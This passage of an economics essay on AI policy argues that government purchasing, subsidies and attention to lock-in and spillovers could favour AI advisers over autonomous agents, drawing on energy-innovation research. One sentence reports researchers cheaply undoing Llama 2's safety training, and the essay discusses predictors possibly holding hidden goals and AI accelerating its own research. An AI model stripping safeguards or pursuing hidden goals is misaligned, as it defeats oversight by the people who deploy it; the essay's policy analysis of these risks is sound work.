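Few buyers influence a market as much as the American government influences health care. Acemoglu and colleagues report that public insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023. Governments also pay for 92% of school education and 39% of higher education.

The government has used this influence before, to spread electronic health records. A 2009 law paid hospitals and doctors to adopt them, with up to $44,000 per doctor through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. It later cut Medicare payments to those that had not adopted them. In less than a decade, the share of hospitals using electronic records rose from about 10% to nearly all. Some of that would have happened anyway. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found that after the law, the yearly adoption rate rose from 3.2%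 to 14.2% among hospitals eligible for the payments, and from 0.1% to 3.3% among those that were not. This suggests the law added about eight percentage points a year.

The subsidy paid only for certified software, so the certification test influenced what companies built. The test required eClinicalWorks to show that its program could look up standard drug codes. According to the US Justice Department, the company typed the test's 16 codes directly into the software instead of connecting a complete database. It paid $155 million in 2017 to settle the case. Practice Fusion took money from an opioid maker to add alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. The software only gave advice, and doctors made every decision. The company paid $145 million in 2020 to resolve the case.

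The government does not buy most hospitals' software, so it can influence that software most through the care it pays for. Since 2022 the American Medical Association, which maintains doctors' billing codes, has classified medical AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Medicare could pay more for care in which the software assists and a clinician decides. However, one product in the autonomous category only examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Although it reaches a conclusion without a doctor, it poses little risk of the kind that worries Bengio or Aguirre. A rule against every autonomous code would discourage some of the narrowest tools in medicine.

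Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare could also pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. This might help a clinic with no doctor at night more than a software subsidy would, because the clinic could then be paid for the care its nurse practitioners provide. The law would first have to allow them to provide it, and doctors' organisations have long opposed letting nurse practitioners do more.

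Schools have a larger share of public money, but their purchasing is less centralized because about 13,000 districts buy for themselves. A state could still set common terms, for example by buying tutoring software that suggests exercises to a teacher and excluding software that sets and marks work by itself.

### A commitment to buy a diagnostic adviser

Suppose a government wanted a predictor that helps nurses and doctors diagnose patients in ordinary clinics. It could promise $1 billion, about 0.05% of what American public insurance spent on health care in 2023. The fund would pay developers $10 per patient for the first 100 million patients, on top of the $2 the clinic pays. In return, developers would have to keep supplying the predictor at $2 for ten years. These terms copy the vaccine commitment, but with invented figures.

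To qualify, a predictor would have to pass a trial in which clinicians used it for a randomly chosen group of patients and worked without it for the rest. Ninety days later, researchers would check what had really been wrong with each patient. Clinicians would have to miss a quarter fewer serious illnesses with the predictor than without it. Its probabilities would also have to be accurate, so that about 20% of the patients it gave a 20% chance of an illness had that illness. The software could not order tests, prescribe drugs or contact patients.

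Whether developers would enter depends on how much they trust the government to pay. Suppose three developers expect to share the fund equally, at $333 million each, and that $2 just covers the cost of running the predictor. Each has to spend $100 million on development and has a 50% chance of passing the trial. A developer that is 90% sure the government will pay expects to receive $150 million, so it enters. One that is only 60% sure expects $100 million, which would only cover its development costs, so it has no reason to enter. A government with a history of cancelling programmes would need to offer a larger fund or put the money where it could not take it back.

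A hospital might still choose an agent over a successful predictor. In the earlier example of a well-staffed hospital, an agent cost $20 per patient, while a predictor and ten minutes of a doctor's time cost $45. Even if the developer passed on the whole $10, the predictor and the doctor's time would still cost $35. The doctor's time is the main expense, so the trial should also reward predictors that save time. But the quickest way to save time is to have the doctor approve every recommendation without checking it, which would effectively make the predictor an agent.

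Developers would find other ways to earn the money without serving its purpose.

| Likely loophole | Possible safeguard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the software to the trial, as eClinicalWorks did | Repeat the test each year with new patients | Trials never end |
| Making advice easy to accept and slow to question | Give clinicians practice cases with deliberately wrong advice, and require them to catch at least half | Takes up clinicians' time |
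| Selling the predictor as part of an agent | Make the developer return the money | Fewer developers would enter |
| Counting one illness as several patients | Pay once per illness | Disputes about where one illness ends |

The sale of the predictor as a component is the hardest outcome to prevent. A repayment clause could stop the developer from selling it that way, but a company that already builds agents could still use what it learned from the project to improve them. A government could exclude such companies, but they are the most likely to pass the trial. For a first purchase commitment, it might be better to include them and find out whether the adviser works at all.

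### What governments are buying

In practice, governments are mostly asking for agents. The US Defense Department had already hired four companies to develop military agents when it published an AI strategy in January 2026. The strategy includes one project for agents in battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another for agents in office work. In February the department used its buying power against a restriction on autonomy when it broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

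Civilian agencies are less consistent. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration offered agents to all its staff for optional use. In January 2026, the British government chose Anthropic to build an assistant that would answer job seekers' questions and guide them through public services. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to supply American federal agencies for $1 each for a year. At that price the companies were subsidising the government, presumably to win future customers, and the agreements gave them no immediate reason to prefer one design over another.

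Medicare buys one kind of AI advice. Since January 2026, in six states, it has used technology companies to help decide whether certain procedures are necessary before it pays for them. The companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, which gives them a reason to build software that recommends refusing. A clinician has to confirm any refusal, but that does not remove the incentive.

China has the most explicit targets. Its "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Because the targets combine devices and agents, a phone with a good assistant may count towards them. Some local governments have been more specific. In March 2026, districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed subsidies for businesses that use OpenClaw, an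 open-source agent, while national authorities were warning about its security.

Nobody has added up how much public money goes to agents and how much to advisers, and many contracts cover both. But no large government appears to have a target for advisers comparable to China's target for agents, and the Canadian and German funding for LawZero covers research without any commitment to buy the result. Public demand therefore adds to the existing private demand for agents, partly because of how officials write their requirements. A tender for an agent to help job seekers excludes an adviser for job-centre staff before anyone has compared the two, whereas a tender for getting people into work sooner would let both compete.

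## Path dependence and the cost of waiting

Agents already have a large private market, and many public contracts add to it. Sales give developers money, data and experience to improve the next agent, so changing direction may become harder every year. Car makers showed this pattern, since their past work on petrol engines did far more to help them invent new petrol engines than clean cars. American electricity is a more discouraging example, because research there had been moving towards clean energy and then turned back.

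### When cheap gas displaced clean research

Between 2007 and 2018, American production of natural gas from shale rose more than twelvefold, as companies got better at drilling sideways and fracturing rock. Gas emits much less carbon than coal, and Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, estimate that the boom at first cut the electricity sector's emissions by about 4.5% as power companies switched from coal to gas. But clean energy invention fell sharply over much the same period. Renewable energy's share of American patent applications fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. American inventors filed 2,955 patents on renewables, nuclear power and biofuels in 2009, 1,755 in 2013 and 860 in 2016.

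In the model, energy comes from coal, gas or clean sources, and researchers choose whether to improve fossil-fuel power plants or clean technology. Gas plants need gas, so cheaper gas makes it more profitable to invent better gas plants. Better plants then make gas power cheaper still, which attracts more researchers.

The immediate effect on emissions could go either way. A 1% improvement in gas extraction changes emissions, in per cent, by

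f × [ε(p − θ) + θ(λ + (1 − λ)ω)]

where f is the fuel's share of the cost of gas power, θ is gas's share of spending on energy, p is its share of emissions, and ω is energy's share of the economy. ε measures how readily buyers switch between fuels, and λ how readily the economy replaces energy with other inputs. The term with ε covers the fuels that gas replaces, and the rest covers the extra energy people use because it is cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues set ε at 1.86 and λ at 0.4. Suppose f is 60%, θ is 20% and ω is 3%. If gas produces 12% of emissions, a 10% improvement in extraction cuts emissions by about 0.4%. If it produces 18%, because clean sources already supply much of the other energy, emissions rise by about 0.3%. A safer AI agent would have a similarly mixed effect, since it prevents accidents where it replaces a reckless agent but may cause some where it replaces an adviser.

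The long-run effect depends on how advanced clean technology is when the boom arrives. If it is advanced enough, researchers still move to it, but later. If it is far behind, they would have stayed with fossil fuels even without the boom. In between, the boom permanently keeps researchers on fossil fuels when they would otherwise have moved to clean energy. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a fossil-fuel trap.

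With American policies as they were from 2006 to 2020, the model ends in the trap. If the clean-energy support in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is made permanent, the country escapes, but much later than it would have without the boom. In both cases, the boom leaves emissions from electricity 30–35% higher in 2100. The loss is equivalent to 1.5% of yearly consumption under the old policies and about 0.4% under a permanent Act. In July 2025 Congress voted to end the tax credits for most new wind and solar projects early, so the case with permanent support no longer describes American policy.

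The link between gas prices and invention is fairly weak. Across 29 countries between 1978 and 2016, a 10% fall in the price of gas was followed two years later by a fall of about 2.5% in the ratio of clean to fossil-fuel patents. At that rate, halving the price would lower the ratio by only about 16%, whereas clean filings by American inventors fell by 71%. The estimate excludes worldwide price changes, and Acemoglu and colleagues find a stronger link when they include them. Still, something else probably contributed to the drop in filings.

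Cheap Chinese solar panels are one possible explanation for the fall in clean patenting, but American wind power patents fell too, and so did clean patenting in China. Public research budgets show no similar fall that would explain it. Inventors may have used up the easier ideas, and Acemoglu and colleagues cannot rule this out. Clean patenting also fell in France and Germany, which produce no shale gas, and this could point to a general shortage of ideas. But gas might still have influenced European inventors, because they sell to North America and Europe's own gas supply was growing.

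With the best carbon tax and research subsidy, the boom in cheap gas would have made the country better off. But the subsidy for clean research generally has to rise when gas gets cheaper, because fossil-fuel research immediately becomes more profitable while the long-run value of clean research changes much less. By the same reasoning, a government that funds safer agents, for example through LawZero's guardrail, should increase its support for other designs at the same time if it wants researchers to keep working on them.

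### How strong each source of lock-in is in AI

A lead is hard to overcome only if rivals can't use the leader's advantages. Accumulated knowledge is therefore a fairly weak source of lock-in, because agents and advisers often use the same language model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, on the chatbot model GPT-4o. A company that switched from agents to advisers could keep most of its knowledge, losing mainly its experience with long tasks. It would lose more by switching to Scientist AI, which requires a different kind of training.

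Hardware also does little to hinder switching between agents and advisers, though it can be a strong barrier to other changes. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better. As chips become more specialised, trying something else gets more expensive. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applied this argument to the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. It warned that chips designed for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it piece by piece. Google and the start-up Inception Labs showed text diffusion models in 2025, but transformers still dominate, so Hooker's argument has held up well.

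However, agents and advisers run on the same chips, and a predictor built from an ordinary language model could run on them too. If Scientist AI turned out to need unusual hardware, a funder would have some influence over whether it became available. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them.

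Skilled people are a stronger source of lock-in, mainly because of who employs them. Most new American AI PhDs go into industry, and companies that sell agents have little reason to let their staff work on something else. The skills themselves probably transfer more easily than those of the medical scientists Myers studied.

Data from use favours agents more clearly. An agent that repairs a program leaves a record of every step, and the program's tests show whether the repair worked. Developers can use tasks like this for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. An adviser's record often stops when the user closes the window, so the developer may never learn whether the advice was good.

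Reinforcement learning already seems to have sped up progress in agents. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete in about half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets.

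Money is probably the strongest source of lock-in. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. Companies can use this revenue to buy more computing power, which helps them make products that bring in more revenue. If private research budgets grew as fast as revenue did in 2025, a fixed grant equal to 1% of them would equal less than 0.05% two years later. However, some of the revenue comes from chatbots, so companies could still move towards advisers if customers did.

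Benchmarks also favour agents, but they would be the cheapest thing to change. Time horizons and the Remote Labor Index both measure what an AI system finishes by itself, so a company whose AI adviser halved the errors of human accountants would not score higher on either. A government could fund a public test of how well professionals work with different AI advisers for the price of a few research grants, and developers would then have a score to compete on.

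AI research was already becoming less varied before companies turned to agents. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger and co-authors measured the range of topics in AI papers. The range widened as researchers tried deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) in new settings, then stagnated and perhaps began to shrink. Companies covered fewer topics than universities, concentrating on language, vision, information retrieval and the infrastructure for training large models, and doing less work on health or on ethical and legal questions. Smaller universities seemed to help preserve variety. Klinger and co-authors suspected that joint projects with companies drew academics towards the dominant methods.

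Since then, companies have built general models from two of those specialities, language and large-scale training, and now apply them to subjects they once neglected, including protein design. A field's methods can therefore narrow while its applications spread. The narrowing of methods is the bigger concern for anyone who wants less agentic designs, because it leaves fewer people working on alternatives for a funder to support.

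### When the leading design does the research

Unlike a petrol engine, an agent can help develop its successor by writing, running and debugging the software. None of the energy models includes this kind of feedback.

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

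The figure of two is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3, and Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, the easiest kind for training and testing agents.

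If the estimate is right, the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments stays on its old path, then

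speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

so labour must speed up by a factor of about four to nine. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12. The result depends heavily on the square root, and if labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

In September OpenAI described how it was using AI to accelerate its own research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

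Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Its October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI was automating some parts of research but that people remained involved, with "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both can be true, because AI can do a large share of the work while something else, such as computing power, limits the overall pace. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it addressed that question directly.

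A company can sell better agents and also use them in its own research, so it has two reasons to improve them. Suppose improving either an agent or an adviser would bring in $1 billion from customers. If the better agent would also save the company $500 million in research costs, and the better adviser only $100 million, the company would choose to improve the agent. A tax or purchase commitment that only equalized sales revenue would leave this $400 million advantage in place. Charging companies for harm, or taxing the computing power they use themselves, would offset some of it.

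How far this locks in agents depends on which developers get the most help from them. A team that builds predictors can speed up its programming by renting the same public agents as anyone else. But the leading companies use stronger models internally before releasing them, and can afford to run far more copies. A small group such as LawZero therefore probably speeds up somewhat, but less than its rivals.

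### Two years of waiting

Governments take about as long to pass a law on AI as on energy, but AI advances much more than energy technology in that time. In the earlier energy example, clean technology started half as productive as dirty technology, which improved by 10% every five years. Waiting two years would widen the gap by about 4% and raise the initial subsidy only from 62% to 63% of research costs.

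The table applies the same formula to AI. It assumes that less agentic systems start half as productive as agents and that ε is 3. The rates of improvement are invented, and each design improves only while researchers are working on it.

| Rate of improvement | Opening subsidy, starting now | Opening subsidy, after two years | Length, starting now | Length, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
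| Both designs 10% every six months | 62% of costs | 77% | 4 years | 6 years |
| Both designs 10% every three months | 62% | 86% | 2 years | 4 years |
| Agents 10% every three months, less agentic systems 10% every six | 81% | 93% | About 7 years | About 11 years |

If AI speeds up research on both designs equally, a government that acts immediately benefits, because the alternative catches up in half the time. Each year of waiting still lengthens the subsidy by only one year. But the gap is wider when the subsidy starts, so the subsidy has to cover more of the cost.

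If only research on agents speeds up, each year of waiting adds two years of subsidy. The subsidy must also continue until the alternative is about 75% better than agents, because researchers would otherwise return to agents, where they make faster progress. The truth is probably somewhere between the last two rows. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, so researchers who now do a year's work in a month would soon do it in less. In that case, even the bottom row would underestimate the effect of waiting.

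Waiting also has a benefit that the table leaves out. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, and a government that waited for them would know more about whether the design worked before paying for most of the research. It could learn much of this by funding small trials now. They would not stop the gap from widening, but they would give the government people and results to build on if it later decided to spend more.

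### How quickly AI has changed direction before

The table assumes that the leader's advantage lasts until a rival gradually overtakes it, but AI's history gives reasons to doubt that. In 2012 most researchers working on object recognition still designed by hand the features a computer should look for in photographs. That year AlexNet, a neural network that three researchers in Toronto trained on two graphics chips made for video games, won the field's main contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within about two years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks, and years of work on hand-designed features had lost most of its value.

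AlexNet also fits Hooker's argument, since neural networks succeeded partly because the right chips already existed. A few researchers had also kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, some with help from a small Canadian research programme started in 2004. A government that wants an alternative to agents ready when an opportunity arises could follow that example at little cost.

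The move to reasoning models was quicker still. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a rival in January 2025, and within months most leading developers had their own. They could move quickly because they kept the same chips and much of the same base technology. A car maker that switches to electric engines, by contrast, has to rebuild its factories, and its customers need somewhere to charge. The Decoder reports that a growing number of AI researchers consider language models a dead end and want new architectures. Another change may therefore follow, though a new architecture would not necessarily be less agentic.

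Such breaks make waiting less harmful. If each year brought a 20% chance of a new method that erased the existing lead, any lead agents gained today would have a 36% chance of disappearing within two years. Lock-in is therefore probably weaker in AI than in cars or power plants, where equipment lasts for decades.

But researchers adopted neural networks and reasoning models because they worked better and promised to earn more. Nobody had to persuade companies to give up a product that customers preferred. These episodes show that AI developers can change direction easily, but they are much weaker evidence that developers would do so for a safer but less profitable design. Developers could also switch back easily. A subsidy might move researchers to less agentic systems within two years, but a cheaper or safer agent could draw them away again just as fast, as shale gas did in energy.

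## Knowledge that spills over between designs

AI developers can change direction quickly because much of what they know applies to more than one design. For the same reason, government funding for research on predictors may also improve agents.

When one team's work on predictors helps other teams build better ones, each advance makes the next predictor easier to build. That is a reason to subsidise the work, as Hémous argued for solar panels. But if the work also helps people build better agents, the subsidy improves both designs, so the gap between them closes more slowly or not at all.

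### What patents reveal about energy research

Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations partly record who learned from whom. Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013), in *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, counted about three million citations to more than a million inventions in electricity generation, cars, fuels and lighting. Clean patents received 43% more citations (53% if the estimate is converted exactly) than dirty patents from the same field, year and patent office, excluding inventors' citations of their own work. Grey patents received more citations than dirty ones but fewer than clean ones. The clean advantage ranged from 23% for fuels to 160% for lighting, but the lighting figure rests on only 209 patents for old-fashioned bulbs.

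Their 2017 version, which covers only cars and electricity, also looked at where the citations came from. Some came from distant technologies. A patent for a hybrid car led to one for limiting the current from a hybrid's battery, which led to one for an X-ray machine. Clean patents received 46% more citations from their own technical class than dirty patents did, and 25% more from other classes. A technical class for vehicles can include both electric and petrol cars, so some of the citations from the same class may come from dirty patents. The larger gap within classes therefore doesn't show that most of the extra knowledge stays within a design.

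Clean patents probably get more citations mainly because they are new, rather than because they are clean. Patents in information technology, nanotechnology and robotics received even more citations. Agents are about as new as predictors, so these results give no reason to think that research on predictors spreads further than research on agents.

*Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies* (Jee and Srivastav, 2024) measures how often clean inventions build on dirty ones. Among American patents granted between 1976 and 2020, 7.5% of clean patents cited a dirty patent directly. About 65% had only an indirect link, through a chain of other patents, and 27% had no link at all. Geothermal inventions built heavily on dirty technology because they need the oil industry's drilling and surveying skills, while solar panels used almost none of it. Jee and Srivastav left out 31,053 patents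 that counted as both clean and dirty, so these figures understate the overlap. The overlap is probably larger still in AI, where an agent and an adviser can share a language model.

Citations also miss many spillovers. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) measured spillovers without relying on citations. They studied the US Department of Energy's grants to small businesses, the programme that Howell had examined. Some states add 25% to 100% to any federal grant that a local company wins, so technologies that happen to be popular with companies in those states get extra money for reasons that have little to do with their promise. Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of each call for proposals with the wording of patents in about 10,000 technical classes. They then measured how much patenting rose in classes whose wording was close to the call's and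 in classes where it was less similar.

For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced about three more. According to lecture slides by Myers, each extra $1 million led to 2.94 patents, of which 37% closely matched the grant's subject, 40% partly matched it and 23% were distant from it. A patent on any subject cost the public $340,000, but a closely matching one cost $908,000. Counting spillovers by citations would have missed about half of them. Similarly, half of the extra patents that resulted from National Institutes of Health funding were for diseases other than the intended one.

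A government that wants results in only one field should expect to pay considerably more for each one than the total number of patents implies. However, patents in distant fields aren't necessarily harmful, and the study didn't sort patents into clean and dirty.

### When each design learns from the other

In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in their 2012 energy model that clean and dirty research learn nothing from each other. The productivity of sector j becomes

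A(j,t) = (1 + γη(j)s(j,t)) × F(j)[A(j,t−1), A(k,t−1)]

where k is the other sector. F(j) combines the past knowledge of both sectors into a starting point for new research in sector j, and doubling both kinds of knowledge doubles it. The main results still hold if clean researchers, once they are far ahead, can easily use their own sector's knowledge in place of the other's. In technical terms, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of knowledge must be above 1. Clean technology can then keep advancing after dirty research stops. With an elasticity below 1, clean research would run short of ideas from the dirty side and stall.

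In AI, the condition would fail if predictors always needed the newest language models and only sales of agents could pay for those models. Moving every researcher to predictors would then cut off the supply of new models that predictors depended on.

The footnote's condition covers only spillovers to clean research. Spillovers from predictor research to agents matter at least as much, and extending the earlier worked example can illustrate this. The favoured design again starts half as productive as the leader, ε is 3, and a design improves by 10% in each period when researchers work on it. Now a fixed share of each advance also reaches the other design. If the share is one half, a 10% improvement in one design brings a 5% improvement in the other. This rule is simpler than the footnote's formula, in which a design gains more the further behind it is.

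| Share of each advance that transfers | Neglected design after 8 periods, relative to the leader | Periods of subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 8 |
| Half | 0.34 | 16 |
| Three quarters | 0.42 | 31 |
| Nine tenths | 0.46 | 77 |

Transfer between designs reduces the danger of lock-in, because a neglected design doesn't fall as far behind. It also weakens a subsidy, because the leading design keeps improving while the other catches up. If each period lasts six months, a subsidy that would take four years with no transfer takes eight when half of each advance transfers, and if every advance transferred in full, the gap would never change.

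Meanwhile, the subsidy improves agents. With half of each advance transferring, agents would be about 2.2 times as productive after the 16 periods, although nobody had been working on them. They would do 62% more work than at the start, whereas without any transfer they would do 26% less by the end of the shorter subsidy. The policy would still limit their growth, since without it their work would have grown more than fivefold. But it would never reduce the use of agents, even in the long run, whereas a temporary subsidy was enough to do so in the original example. A government that wanted fewer agents would therefore also need a lasting tax or liability rule.

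Donald (2023), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, modelled learning between technologies in American transport and electricity. Tesla's engineers, for example, made their first prototype by replacing the engine of a petrol car with batteries. Donald found that such learning was strong enough to prevent permanent lock-in, but not to make the transition quick. A carbon price of $51 and a 30% subsidy for clean research would eventually more than double the prevalence of clean technology, but getting halfway there would take over 120 years. In the November 2025 version, Donald argues that spillovers can remove the need for a "big push".

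Donald also derives a rule for setting research subsidies. If polluters pay in full for their emissions, a subsidy should reflect only the value of the knowledge that others gain, and the subsidy for clean energy should be fairly small. If they don't, the subsidy should also depend on how the research changes total emissions. AI is closer to the second case, because companies don't pay for much of the harm that agents might do. A funder following this rule would judge a grant for predictors by its effect on total harm, including harm from any agents that the research improved.

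### From predicting text to using a computer

Language models show how quickly a method for answering questions can become a method for acting. In 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that adding examples of step-by-step reasoning to a large language model's prompt raised its score on arithmetic word problems from 18% to 57%. The aim was to get better answers, and the model took no actions.

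In October of the same year, researchers at Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning steps and actions, such as looking something up on Wikipedia. Given only one or two examples, the model beat systems trained for the tasks by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 in a simulated online shop. Many later agents also alternate between reasoning and acting.

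OpenAI repeated the pattern with reinforcement learning. In February 2025, five months after releasing its reasoning model o1, it used a version of o1's successor, o3, to run Deep Research. This agent searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report.

In early 2022, a funder who wanted better AI advisers could reasonably have paid for research on step-by-step reasoning, and within nine months people would have been using the results to build agents.

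Faster chips also serve both designs, and so does better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some agents already use world models, which are central to Bengio's Scientist AI. Google DeepMind's Dreamer learns a model of a game and practises inside that model, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without copying human players. A better way to learn world models could help a scientist forecast the result of an experiment, but it could also help an agent plan.

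### Which research transfers least

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI research transfers from advisers to agents, so the ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Research | What an agent could gain | Likely transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces that help people decide | Clearer requests for approval | Low |
| Narrow scientific models | A tool for one kind of task | Low, except as a component |
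| Formal verification | Plans and code that software can check | High |
| Calibrated uncertainty | A sense of when to go ahead and when to ask | High |
| Records of how people work | Steps to imitate | High |

Research on interfaces is the safest choice for a funder worried that its research will also help autonomous agents. For example, a team might study how to present two possible diagnoses so that a nurse notices when the software ranks the wrong one first. The findings would mostly be about nurses, so they would be of little use for an agent that works without human review. They could still improve the approval screens of supervised agents, which would make those agents easier to sell.

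A model that predicts protein shapes has learned little that would help an agent book a flight or repair a program. An agent can still use the model when a task involves proteins, as GPT-6.2 did with specialised models. But a grant's terms can restrict the sale of a finished component more easily than they can stop an idea spreading. According to research that Myers cites, companies buy and sell a good deal of technology, so some apparent spillovers are sales.

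Formal verification seems well suited to less agentic AI, because a simple program can check whether a proof or plan meets stated limits. The same program can also score an AI system's attempts automatically, providing the feedback needed for reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind used a proof checker to train AlphaProof, which, together with a geometry system, reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof only proves theorems, but developers can use automatic checks to train coding agents too.

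Calibrated uncertainty, meaning probabilities that match how often things happen, is harder to judge. It would help an agent stop before a likely mistake, which could reduce accidents but also make agents more attractive to customers. A funder might welcome that if it mainly wants less harm, but not if it wants fewer agents. The trustworthy probabilities and proofs central to LawZero's and ARIA's programmes are therefore also among the results that agent developers could use most.

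### Publication and secrecy

A funder can influence where knowledge goes by deciding who sees the results. In the illustration, if agents gain half of each advance in predictors but predictors gain nothing from agents, the subsidy still lasts 16 periods, and each period of delay adds about two more. If only predictors learn from the other design, the subsidy lasts 8 periods, and each period of delay adds only half a period. Publicly funded researchers usually publish their work, while companies that sell agents keep much of theirs secret, so AI may be closer to the first case.

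Publishing a model's weights gives away the most, because others can then retrain the model and its developers can't withdraw it. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. The developers of a predictor would have little reason to expect it to remain without goals if someone retrained it in a similar way.

Keeping the weights private offers only partial protection, because a model's answers also carry knowledge. DeepSeek taught several smaller models to reason by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own reasoning model. A customer could likewise train an agent on a predictor's answers. Hiding some of the output may not help for long. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, but DeepSeek released a competing model about four months later.

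Secrecy also gives up some of the benefits that justified the subsidy. Myers estimates that recipients of the energy grants captured 25–50% of the value of the resulting patents, so at least half went to others. If a predictor team published nothing, both agent developers and other predictor teams would lose this spillover. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether the predictor had hidden goals, and the absence of such goals is the main reason to prefer it to an agent.

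A funder could instead set different rules for different results. It could require teams to publish their interface studies and their tests with human decision-makers, but keep a predictor's weights on a public computing facility, where approved researchers could examine them but not copy them. Established groups would probably find it easier to get approved. Training methods would be the hardest results to contain, because researchers take what they know to their next jobs, many of which are at companies that build agents.

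## Competition between firms and between countries

If a government discourages the development of AI agents, the people who know how to build them and the business of selling them can move abroad, and foreign developers may build them instead. Economists call this leakage, the movement of a discouraged activity to firms or countries that the policy does not reach. A carbon tax, for example, can drive a steelworks abroad, but foreign inventors may also copy the clean technology that the tax led to.

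### When one country's clean research is enough

In an extension of their 2012 energy model, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the world into a North, which invents machines, and a South, which copies them. Only the North has a climate policy, and each country makes its own energy. A Southern firm that copies a machine gets the best Northern version, so the South's choice depends partly on what the North has been improving. The profit from copying clean machines, relative to dirty ones, is

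Π(S,c)/Π(S,d) = [κ(c)/κ(d)] × [A(S,c)/A(S,d)]^(−φ−1) × [A(N,c)/A(N,d)]

where κ is the chance of copying successfully, A is productivity, and N and S are North and South. With the values from the worked example (ε = 3 and α = 1/3), the exponent on the middle bracket is 1/3. If Southern clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones and both kinds are equally easy to copy, Southern firms switch once the North's clean machines are about 26% better than its dirty ones. The North's subsidy in that example lasted eight periods. Two periods later its clean machines would pass the 26% mark, and the South would switch without any policy of its own.

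As before, dirty production then falls only if clean and dirty energy are strong substitutes. *The environment and directed technical change in a North-South model*, a later paper by Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Hémous, calls the conditions under which the North can succeed alone "restrictive". Clean and dirty inputs must be substitutes in both countries, the South must copy Northern technology, and the two countries must not trade with each other.

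Trade matters because it lets each country specialise. When the North taxes dirty production and improves clean machines, the South gains an advantage in dirty goods and may end up making nothing else. If it does, it has no use for clean machines, so nobody there copies them. In a 2013 presentation of the North-South model, Acemoglu, Aghion and Hémous show that trade can cause a Northern policy to fail to prevent a disaster that it would otherwise have prevented.

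In the model in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technical Change in a Global Economy* (Hémous 2012), Southern scientists can invent as well as copy. Countries trade a polluting good, such as metals or chemicals, for one that doesn't pollute. Each country does more research on whatever it exports, so a small initial advantage grows.

| Policy in the North alone | Result when the South starts with the advantage in the polluting good |
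|---|---|
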